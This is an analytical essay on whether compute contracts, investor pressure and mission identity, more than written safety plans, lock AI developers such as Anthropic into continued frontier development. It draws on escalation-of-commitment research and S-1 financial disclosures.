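# Whether sunk capital and organizational identity, rather than written plans, lock AI developers into their course

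## What lock-in means and how the dispute arose

Lock-in is a state in which past choices make it harder to change course, whether or not the course is still the best one. The idea comes from the study of firms and projects, and people who argue about AI safety now apply it to the companies building the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most things, and they acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous. If evidence emerged against what they are doing, they might still find it hard to slow down, change methods or stop. People disagree about why. Some suspect detailed written plans, while others point to the money the companies have committed and to their sense of what they exist to do.

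### The exchange over safety plans

The dispute grew out of critics' request that each developer publish an end-to-end safety plan, setting out how it intends to get safely from present systems to superintelligence (AI far beyond human intellect). *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, asked for a plan that would work if very powerful AI arrived soon. It called the existing lists of ideas insufficient for the stakes, while granting that they were not meant as full plans. One of those lists was Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, which lays out safety goals in stages. A reader's comment on it explains what an end-to-end plan would add, which is a clear exit state (the situation in which the developer can hand over or stand down) and an argument that this state is acceptable. Without both, no one could check whether the earlier steps lead there.

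Critics also want more detailed plans. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that alignment "plans" are often too vague to criticize. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster by default, similarly calls on companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to publicly quantify that belief. Euronews (2025) reported that, at the end of that year, analysts found no testable plan for maintaining human control at any of eight leading developers.

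Defenders answer that such plans are premature. Google DeepMind called its account of its safety approach "a roadmap rather than a solution" (quoted in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy*, 2025) because many research problems remain open. One is how to quantify a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. Some defenders would rather have a playbook of moves that each help a little, and do more of whatever works. One critic replies that the Apollo and Manhattan projects probably had a high-level list of approaches early on, even if the details later changed. The dispute is partly about what counts as a plan. Google DeepMind has one if a plan is a list of core problems with candidate solutions to try, but a roadmap is not enough if a plan must include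 an exit state and an argument for it.

One defense of leaving the later steps open goes further and holds that a detailed plan would do harm. On this view, people who have written and announced a plan grow attached to it and keep putting resources into it after the evidence has changed, while a developer without a fixed plan for the later steps can follow the evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on a hypothetical US government project, however, recommends both keeping the option to pivot away from rapid development and planning for the end state from the beginning. It leaves open whether an organization could do both.

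The present dispute centers on the reply that developers are committed even without a written plan. They sign data-center contracts and raise money on expectations of growth. They also have a mission narrative, an account of why their building advanced AI is good for the world. Over time, this narrative becomes part of their organizational identity, which is what members and outsiders see as central and lasting about the organization. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the writer Cal Newport describes how such a belief might work, arguing that people who think humanity's fate rests on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. On this view, leaving the plan unwritten doesn't free developers to change course, and may only keep outsiders from seeing how committed they already are.

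### Plans and frameworks

Developers have published a good deal about safety, mostly in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company tests its models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add protections before going further. A framework may also contain a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which work is to halt or be reconsidered.

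People often call these documents plans, as in the title *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also used the word but then withdrew it. The essay reviewed early versions, which the companies have since revised. OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind whenever it grew sixfold, but none specified which tests it would run on future models. The essay called the result a "plan to make a plan". It called for a named test at a set time, a score that triggers a named safeguard, and evidence that the test and the safeguard work.

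Even that would only be a better framework. It would tell a company what to do when a model crosses a line, but little about how to reach superintelligence safely, which is the part people have thought about least. *Have we already lost?*, looking back at the AI safety community's strategy as of 2024, recalls that the least effort went into the final step, turning the work of AI assistants into technical and policy solutions. Many hoped simply to "wing it". The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) distinguishes frameworks from plans. It lists the Frontier Safety Framework under governance and notes separately that it found no public quantitative safety plan.

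The difference between frameworks and end-to-end plans affects what counts as evidence. Companies write stopping rules to bind themselves, so a framework that constrains its author is working as intended, whereas attachment to an end-to-end plan would be an unwanted side effect. When a company drops a stopping rule, we learn that one written promise did not hold, but rather little about whether its staff would cling to a detailed strategy they had spent years carrying out. Developers have published frameworks but hardly any end-to-end plans, so most of the available history concerns frameworks.

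### What a developer can be locked into

"Locked in" also needs an object. A developer might find it costly to give up building advanced AI at all, to change its pace, to change its technical approach, or to change a particular safety strategy. A force that holds one of these in place can leave another free:

- A mission narrative on which careful people must be the ones to build advanced AI makes it hard to leave the field. It leaves the pace open, since a company could tell the same story while moving at half the speed.
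- Investors who expect revenue to double every year press on the pace. They may not care which technical approach produces the revenue.
- A staff whose skills and software all concern large language models makes a change of technical approach expensive. The same staff could train the next model this year or in three years' time.
- Whatever keeps companies building can leave their safety strategy loose. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the "red lines" at which they would halt development, as 민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reported. Development carried on.

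The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly concerned with different decisions. The worry about detailed plans is mainly about safety strategy and technical approach, since a company might stick with a method of controlling AI that has stopped working. Contracts and mission narratives bear most directly on whether to build and how fast, so both sides could be right. The reply defeats the defense only if capital and identity also lock in the safety strategy, or if they matter so much more that attachment to a strategy hardly counts.

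### Sunk costs, contracts and escalation

People in this debate tend to conflate four further terms. A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A non-cancellable commitment is a future payment that a company owes under contract whether or not it uses the capacity. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course because of what has already gone into it. Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep following a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. The standard example is a pilot who continues to the destination in worsening weather.

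A little algebra separates the financial reasons for continuing from the psychological ones. Suppose a developer has already spent S, owes K under contract whether or not it continues, and would have to spend a further c to continue. Continuing would bring in V, while stopping would bring in W, perhaps from leasing the unused computers to someone else.

Carry on: V − c − K − S

Stop: W − K − S

S and K appear in both lines and cancel, so continuing is better for the developer only if V − c is greater than W. An unbiased decision-maker would not treat the money spent or the money owed as a reason to continue.

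A contract can hold a company to a course it would not choose afresh, even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose computing capacity costs $5 billion, the research that uses it costs $2 billion, and the expected return is $6 billion. A developer should not start this project, because it would lose $1 billion. Once the developer has signed a contract for the capacity, however, it owes the $5 billion either way, and spending another $2 billion brings in an expected $6 billion. It should then continue unless it can lease out the capacity for more than $4 billion. Money already spent can have the same effect if it leaves behind something useful, such as a nearly finished building. A company that stops must also find the cash to pay what it owes under the contract, which is harder if stopping cuts off its revenue.

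In escalation, the past does affect the decision. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar when a rival was already selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million. When it had spent nothing, 10 of 60 would spend $1 million to start the project. Sunk costs also seemed to affect people's forecasts. In a further experiment, students whose scenario included the earlier spending put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent for the others.

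When a company keeps spending on a disappointing project, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is escalating out of bias or persisting sensibly, based on the calculation described above. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a simulation in which decision-makers invest past the point where benefits equal costs without making any decision error.

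Plan continuation bias occurs when people keep following a plan and fail to act on a change in circumstances. It can happen without losses or extra spending. A laboratory is escalating if it doubles the budget of a failing safety method because it has already spent so much on it, whereas it shows plan continuation bias if it keeps working through its old list of steps after the technology has changed. People who warn that detailed plans lead to escalation seem to be partly concerned about plan continuation bias, which experiments on escalation do not test.

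### Staw's experiment

The founding result on escalation comes from *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. He had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company in decline. The directors had approved an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that someone else had chosen it. The scenario then moved ahead five years. Some students saw figures in which the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and some saw the reverse. Every student then had $20 million to split between the divisions as they liked.

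*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8 percent of the new money, about $13 million, if it had done badly, and 46.0 percent, or $9.2 million, if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the first choice, which suggested that personal responsibility was the cause. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), a review, described how this commitment could reinforce itself, since people who have suffered a setback can often hope to win back their losses by committing more.

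Staw's result is less solid than its fame suggests. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his students had too little information to tell which division would repay new money better, so either choice could have been rational. The experiment showed that responsibility changed people's choices, but not whether those choices were wrong. When Armstrong and colleagues moved the exercise to advertising and product design, with 365 participants, the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's in five of seven comparisons and not statistically significant in the other two. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reused Staw's original scenario in Polish, also with 365 people in the final sample. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and it made no detectable difference who had chosen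 it. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but these results don't support assuming it by default.

Staw's students also had no plan to follow. Making a choice was apparently enough to cause escalation. The closest thing to a written plan was a short justification that Staw requested from those who made the first decision. Białek and colleagues left this step out and found no escalation, but Armstrong and colleagues kept it and found none either, so these results don't show that writing the justification caused escalation in Staw's study.

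If escalation is a fragile effect, the case against detailed plans is weaker, and so is the reply wherever it relies on executives putting more money into failing projects because of what they have already spent. The reply's argument from contracts is safer, because its arithmetic applies even to people with no bias.

### Three claims in one

The thesis that capital and identity, more than written plans, lock developers in bundles together three claims:

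- Capital and organizational identity create commitment even when a developer has no plan.
- The commitment they create outweighs whatever a written plan would add.
- A developer that leaves its plan unwritten conceals its commitment and does not avoid it.

One can accept the first claim and reject the others. Supporting it requires cases in which a developer's own past spending or self-image kept it on course. Showing that a company carried on is not enough, because a close rival would give even a new company a reason to do so. The claim about relative weight requires cases where the forces conflict, such as when a written stopping rule calls for a halt while contracts and investors push for going ahead.

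The lack of a published plan conceals a commitment only if outsiders cannot see that commitment by other means and a plan would reveal it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive whose strategy closely fits these conditions. The executive said the trick was to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement knew about them. By the time opponents challenged the license, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and stopping would look senseless. A published plan would have exposed this strategy, but it would reveal much less about an AI developer whose data-center contracts already appear in its financial filings.

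## The case that capital and investors hold developers on course

One of the most detailed of these filings is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it on October 26, 2026, amended it several times in November and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. The figures show that Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing power than its present sales would cover. It can meet those bills only by turning the computing power into revenue, and it expects customers to keep paying only if its models stay among the best. A company in this position would have reason to keep building even if its managers made no mistakes and had no attachment to any strategy.

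### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

How firmly a contract holds a company depends on how easily the company can get out of it. Anthropic's terms with five of its largest suppliers differ a good deal:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Google | $111.1 billion in September, about $121 billion by November | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic must pay for any shortfall in use |
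| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to remedy it |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |

Most of these terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The later figure for Google comes from the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

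The Amazon and Google contracts set a minimum that Anthropic must spend. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if Anthropic spends less than the agreed amount on Amazon's cloud, it pays Amazon the difference. Using less compute therefore saves Anthropic money only if its spending would otherwise have exceeded the minimum.

The SpaceX deals are similar in size but much easier for Anthropic to leave. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus as putting the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. If the 90-day notice period in the September draft still applies to the enlarged deals, Anthropic could exit most of them for roughly $9 billion, less than a tenth of their headline value.

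### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, $807 billion and $895 billion. These figures count different things.

The $518 billion comes from the September draft and covers six suppliers. The amounts that CNA lists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to about $414 billion, or 80 percent of the total. Anthropic gave the same percentage for the share that it could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. The other 20 percent is capacity from SpaceX, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and from the chipmaker AMD, worth more than $20 billion.

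MarketWatch estimated the $807 billion figure on October 26, when the public S-1 still did not give a total. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the estimate combines firm commitments with potential spending on other terms, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic must pay.

Anthropic disclosed the $895.4 billion figure in its amendment of November 2. It covers purchase commitments and leases as of September 30, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045. Purchase commitments alone had risen from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals with no fixed dollar amount. These deals are mainly for chips from Google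 and AMD, so the November total leaves out AMD, which the September total included. A later version of the prospectus raised the November total to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

None of these totals is what Anthropic would still owe if it stopped. The November figure appears to include the SpaceX deals, which Anthropic could mostly cancel. The $414 billion is a better guide to lock-in, although it is probably too low now because Anthropic has signed more contracts since.

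Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within twelve months, and about half of the rest falls due by the end of 2030. That works out at a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) similarly estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

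OpenAI's Stargate project is a similarly large infrastructure plan, at $500 billion, but OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so the public has no comparable breakdown of what it would owe if it used less. Developers with similar announced totals could therefore be committed to quite different degrees.

### Why no mistake is needed

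Once a company owes the bill either way, it can make sense to finish a project that was not worth starting. But the company may also have a better use for the chips. Suppose a training run would be worth $6 billion, the compute for it costs $10 billion, and the same chips could earn $8 billion by running the company's existing models for customers. The company's options then have these results, in billions of dollars:

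| | Company can cancel the compute | Company owes the bill anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Train the new model | −4 | −4 |
| Serve customers | −2 | −2 |
| Stop and use nothing | 0 | −10 |

If a company can cancel its compute contract, its best choice is to stop the training run. If the contract is binding, the company does better to use the compute to serve customers, or to keep training if no customers want the capacity. A binding contract commits the company to using the compute, but gives it no reason to prefer training to other uses.

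Contracts matter most when the evidence changes. The training run might look worth $12 billion when the company signs, then only $6 billion after tests reveal a danger that requires expensive safeguards. A company that could cancel would then stop, but one that owed the bill anyway and had no better use for the chips would carry on. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, so a contract can lock a company in without any escalation of commitment.

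A contract can have this effect even if it is only partly binding. If the company could cancel a fifth of its $10 billion bill, roughly the proportion in Anthropic's September draft, stopping would save $2 billion. Any training run worth more than $2 billion would then be better than leaving the chips idle. If the company could cancel the whole bill, the run would have to be worth more than $10 billion. Once most of the bill is fixed, the company needs much stronger evidence against a project to justify stopping it.

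These calculations count only what the project is worth to the company. They include harm to other people only if the company expects to pay for it, such as through lawsuits or lost customers, or if its managers choose to give it weight. A catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders could therefore leave the result almost unchanged. This problem would exist without contracts, but contracts make it worse by lowering how much a project must be worth to the company to justify finishing it.

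### Using compute without training

Anthropic could move chips from training to serving customers fairly easily. It manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Demand has consistently exceeded what it could serve. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of compute that it bought $5 billion worth on a short-term basis, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. If it had halted a large training run that summer, it could have given the chips to waiting customers.

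The contracts are therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause in training, because a developer with unmet demand gives up little current income by training less. They better explain why a developer would resist withdrawing its products, since it would still owe the payments after losing the revenue that covers them.

The distinction between training and selling weakens over a longer period. Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but it had agreed to spend hundreds of billions. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential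 risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

In the worked example, if skipping the training run meant losing $3 billion of later sales to rivals with newer models, serving customers would be worth $5 billion instead of $8 billion, and training would again be the better choice. The extra serving might also bring in less than $8 billion. Anthropic earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, but that is an average, and it might have to cut its prices to sell much more capacity at once. Contracts can therefore push a developer toward training, but the pressure comes from customers' preference for better models, and it is stronger the longer the pause would last.

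A company could also lease its spare chips to someone else. This might be hard for Anthropic, because the chips it leases through Broadcom are TPUs, specialized processors that Broadcom helps Google design. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic could get little for its spare chips, it would have a stronger reason to keep using them itself.

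None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to train a particular model or keep a particular safety method. If a method of controlling AI stopped working, Anthropic would owe Amazon the same amount whether it replaced the method or kept it, so these contracts give it no reason to keep a failing safety strategy.

### Whether firms also honor sunk costs

Capital could also hold developers on course less rationally, if executives continue with projects because of what they have already spent. Some of the best evidence that companies do this comes from mergers. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, studied acquisitions in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a buyer makes a binding agreement to pay 10 million of its shares when they trade at $50, for a total of $500 million. If a rise in the whole stock market takes those shares to $55 before the deal closes, the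 buyer ends up paying $550 million.

This is close to a random experiment because the differences in cost that Guenzel used came from luck. Ordinarily, a company that paid more for a business may have had good reasons to value it highly, so its reluctance to sell proves nothing about sunk costs. Buyers at the 75th percentile of these cost changes later sold off the acquired business at a rate 8 to 9 percent lower than comparable buyers at the 25th percentile. The effect appeared mainly in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in charge, which suggests that it came from that person's attachment to the decision.

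The study is more persuasive than a classroom exercise because the companies were real and a lot of money was at stake. But the effect is modest, and most decisions about whether to keep a business would have been the same whatever the market had done. Selling an acquired company is also only loosely comparable to halting the development of an AI model, which managers may have to decide on within weeks.

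Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of escalation studies, found that people were on average more likely to persist with a failing course if they had sunk more into it or were personally responsible for starting it. That average deserves more weight than any single failed replication of Staw's experiment. However, many of the underlying studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, which may matter a good deal. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, but when participants had real money at stake, those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. Negrini and colleagues suggest that aversion to risk and to losses could explain this reversal.

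Sunk costs in the strict sense probably matter less for Anthropic than the size of its budget suggests, because most of the money is not sunk yet. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the filing on the blog thezvi, calls this the most striking new fact about the company. Its large obligations lie in the future. Executives might treat a signed contract as money already gone, and they would be right to do so for the part that cannot be cancelled.

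### How investors add to the pressure

Shareholders have paid for future growth. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is around 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. A pause that held revenue flat might leave Anthropic able to pay its bills but still cost shareholders much of their investment, because they bought at a price based on further growth.

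Anthropic has told investors much the same thing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company wrote in its S-1 that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, that its success depends on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, and that any failure to do so could harm the business. This is about as close as a company comes to saying publicly that it must keep advancing. These warnings need some discounting, since lawyers write them to protect a company from later lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages, starting with the risk that its models have behaved in unintended and harmful ways. Still, Anthropic will find it awkward to fall behind on purpose after warning shareholders that doing so could harm the business.

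Some of Anthropic's financing gets more expensive if growth disappoints. Under a March 2026 deal, it can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that the lender can exchange for shares) to Broadcom to cover its lease payments. UA.News reports that the interest rate is normally 9 percent but rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, in which case Broadcom could also convert the notes to shares at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add nearly $1.7 billion a year in interest. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, but will release the money in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Terms like these reward expansion and penalize a slowdown, whatever the reason for it. Borrowing from other lenders may also be expensive, since Blackstone expects ratings agencies to place Anthropic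 just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought most or all of a separate $26 billion placement of shares at the listing. These companies gain both when Anthropic buys more compute and when its share price rises. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop rival models, "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

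Employees also have a stake. Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before the listing and set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must wait as long as 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders and other large holders as long as a year. During that time, a decision that lowered the share price would also reduce the value of colleagues' holdings. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicted that the listing would create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. Staff could therefore lose money from a pause, but this doesn't establish that they have pressed for faster releases, and some presumably joined because they wanted the company to be careful.

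*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb in June 2026, argued that neither Anthropic's management, nor its customers, nor the partners financing its compute were set up to enforce a pause. If all three benefit from growth, it is hard to see which of them would. This fairly describes their incentives, but management has more freedom than the others.

### Why the pressure may not be decisive

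Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September and received about $91.6 billion from the public offering before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). With the $26 billion placement, this comes to about $249 billion, more than three times the compute and lease payments due within a year. With no sales, Anthropic could make those payments for about two years, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A pause in training would cost far less because revenue would continue. Anthropic therefore can't plausibly claim that its contracts forbid a six-month pause. Its financial flexibility will shrink toward 2030 as the annual bills grow.

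Outside shareholders also can't outvote the founders. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Amazon has no board seat, and its shares carry no votes. Investors who disliked a pause could not order Anthropic to resume training. They could sell their shares, which would hurt the company because it pays staff partly in shares and may need to raise more money before 2030.

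The law also gives the founders some freedom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who accepted lower profits to avoid a serious danger could cite this duty to justify the decision. But it doesn't require them to pause, and they could cite the same purpose as a reason to stay in business.

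Founder control is also an uncertain protection because Anthropic's voting structure keeps in office the people who signed the compute contracts. Guenzel found sunk-cost effects mainly where the executive who had made the original decision was still in office. The founders also have a financial interest in the share price. Together they own about 10 percent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, which would have brought each of them about $280 million. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares, but a higher price would still give them more to donate.

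Investors don't always want more building. Early in October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and after a sharp fall in technology shares on November 5, some were considering $1.1 trillion. The fall affected the whole market, so these estimates aren't simply a judgment on Anthropic's spending. But concern about spending was widespread. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that worries about capital expenditure and weak demand had slowed the momentum of AI shares somewhat. One investment manager suggested that the market was moving on from a period of "investment in compute at any cost".

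Investors who worry about overspending might resist the next data-center contract, which would limit how locked in Anthropic becomes, but they would have less reason to want existing compute to stand idle. Their effect on training is harder to predict because it depends on how patient they are. Serving customers already brings in much more than it costs, while research and training are the main source of Anthropic's operating losses. An investor who wanted profits next year might therefore ask for less training, while one who expected to hold the shares for ten years would probably ask for more, to protect later sales.

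Investors may also care about safety when it affects the business. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" raises the question of whether developers can scale at all. An incident that led customers to leave or a government to block a model would also hurt shareholders. Investors therefore have a reason to support precautions against visible, near-term failures, but less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that might come years later and that no rival is paying to prevent.

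Capital did not stop Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from asking the whole industry to slow down. He published an essay urging this in September 2026, after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its listing and two months before its shares began trading. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, reads Anthropic's S-1 as showing that the company will not slow down on its own. The founders have the votes to slow down and enough cash for at least a short pause, so their contracts and shareholders cannot fully explain why they would wait for everyone else.

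## The case that mission and identity hold developers on course

Anthropic's founders have built their company around an argument for staying at the frontier of AI, and OpenAI also argues that the world is better off if it keeps building. A mission narrative like this might hold a developer on course even when it has the cash and the votes to stop. Parts of this idea appear in the companies' own writing about themselves, but the narrative's separate effect is harder to show because they also have financial reasons to continue.

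### How a mission can commit an organization

A mission first affects who joins. Suppose 50 researchers think careful companies should build advanced AI, and another 50 think nobody should. If 30 of the supporters apply to a developer but only 5 of the opponents do, about 86 percent of its applicants already accept its basic premise. Staff who later change their minds may resign, which raises the share of supporters among those who remain. Managers can then consult widely inside the company and still hear few arguments against building.

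At Anthropic, commitment to the mission may also bring some voting power. Mowshowitz explains on thezvi that employees receive special shares, which carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These employees and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. People who pledge their stock are probably more attached to the mission than colleagues who don't, but that attachment could make them more cautious as well as more loyal.

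The mission then supplies a reason for each decision. A company that has settled why it exists asks only whether a new contract serves that mission. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), acknowledges that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks weird. He attributes the purchases to a belief in "universal prosperity", which he thinks requires far more AI infrastructure. The belief comes first and justifies the contracts, which then give the company a financial reason to carry on even if the belief weakens. Anthropic also tied its share sale to its mission, presenting it as a step toward reducing AI's risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders' letter to shareholders described "a deeply values-driven organization".

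Finally, the mission makes it embarrassing to change course. A retailer that closes a chain of shops can explain that they lost money, but a developer that has told everyone the world is safer with it at the frontier can't leave so easily, because leaving suggests that it was wrong or is abandoning its duty. The loss of credibility could also be expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's S-1 lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

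This last step applies much less to safety methods. A developer that replaces a failing method of controlling AI can say it found a better one, which fits a safety mission. The mission commits the developer to a safety strategy only if the developer has made that strategy part of how it describes itself.

### Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how its models should behave. In it the company says it occupies a "peculiar position" because it is developing a technology it thinks might be among the most dangerous in history. According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic reasons that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less cautious rivals.

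This argument compares two futures, one with Anthropic at the frontier and one without, so bad news about AI doesn't necessarily count against continuing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if Anthropic stays and 12 percent if it leaves, so that staying lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If new evidence doubles both figures, to 20 and 24 percent, staying lowers the risk by 4 points, and the argument for building AI gets stronger even though AI looks twice as dangerous.

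To count against continuing, an observation would have to show that Anthropic's presence doesn't reduce the risk. Several could:

- Rivals would slow down if Anthropic did, so powerful AI is not coming at the same speed regardless.
- Anthropic's releases push rivals to move faster, and this adds more risk than its safety work removes.
- Anthropic's models and safeguards turn out to be no safer than those of the companies that would take its place.
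- Anthropic could do its safety research and influence policy nearly as well with models a year behind the best.

Most of these are hard to check because they depend on what other companies would have done. Anthropic's leaders could sincerely hold the view for years without seeing decisive evidence for or against it.

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* considered the possibility that the safety problem has no solution. Anthropic's job would then be to provide evidence that current techniques are insufficient and "to push for halting AI progress", as the Future of Life Institute quotes it. This is an exit condition, but Anthropic gave no threshold for it. A company can also push for everyone to halt while it continues building.

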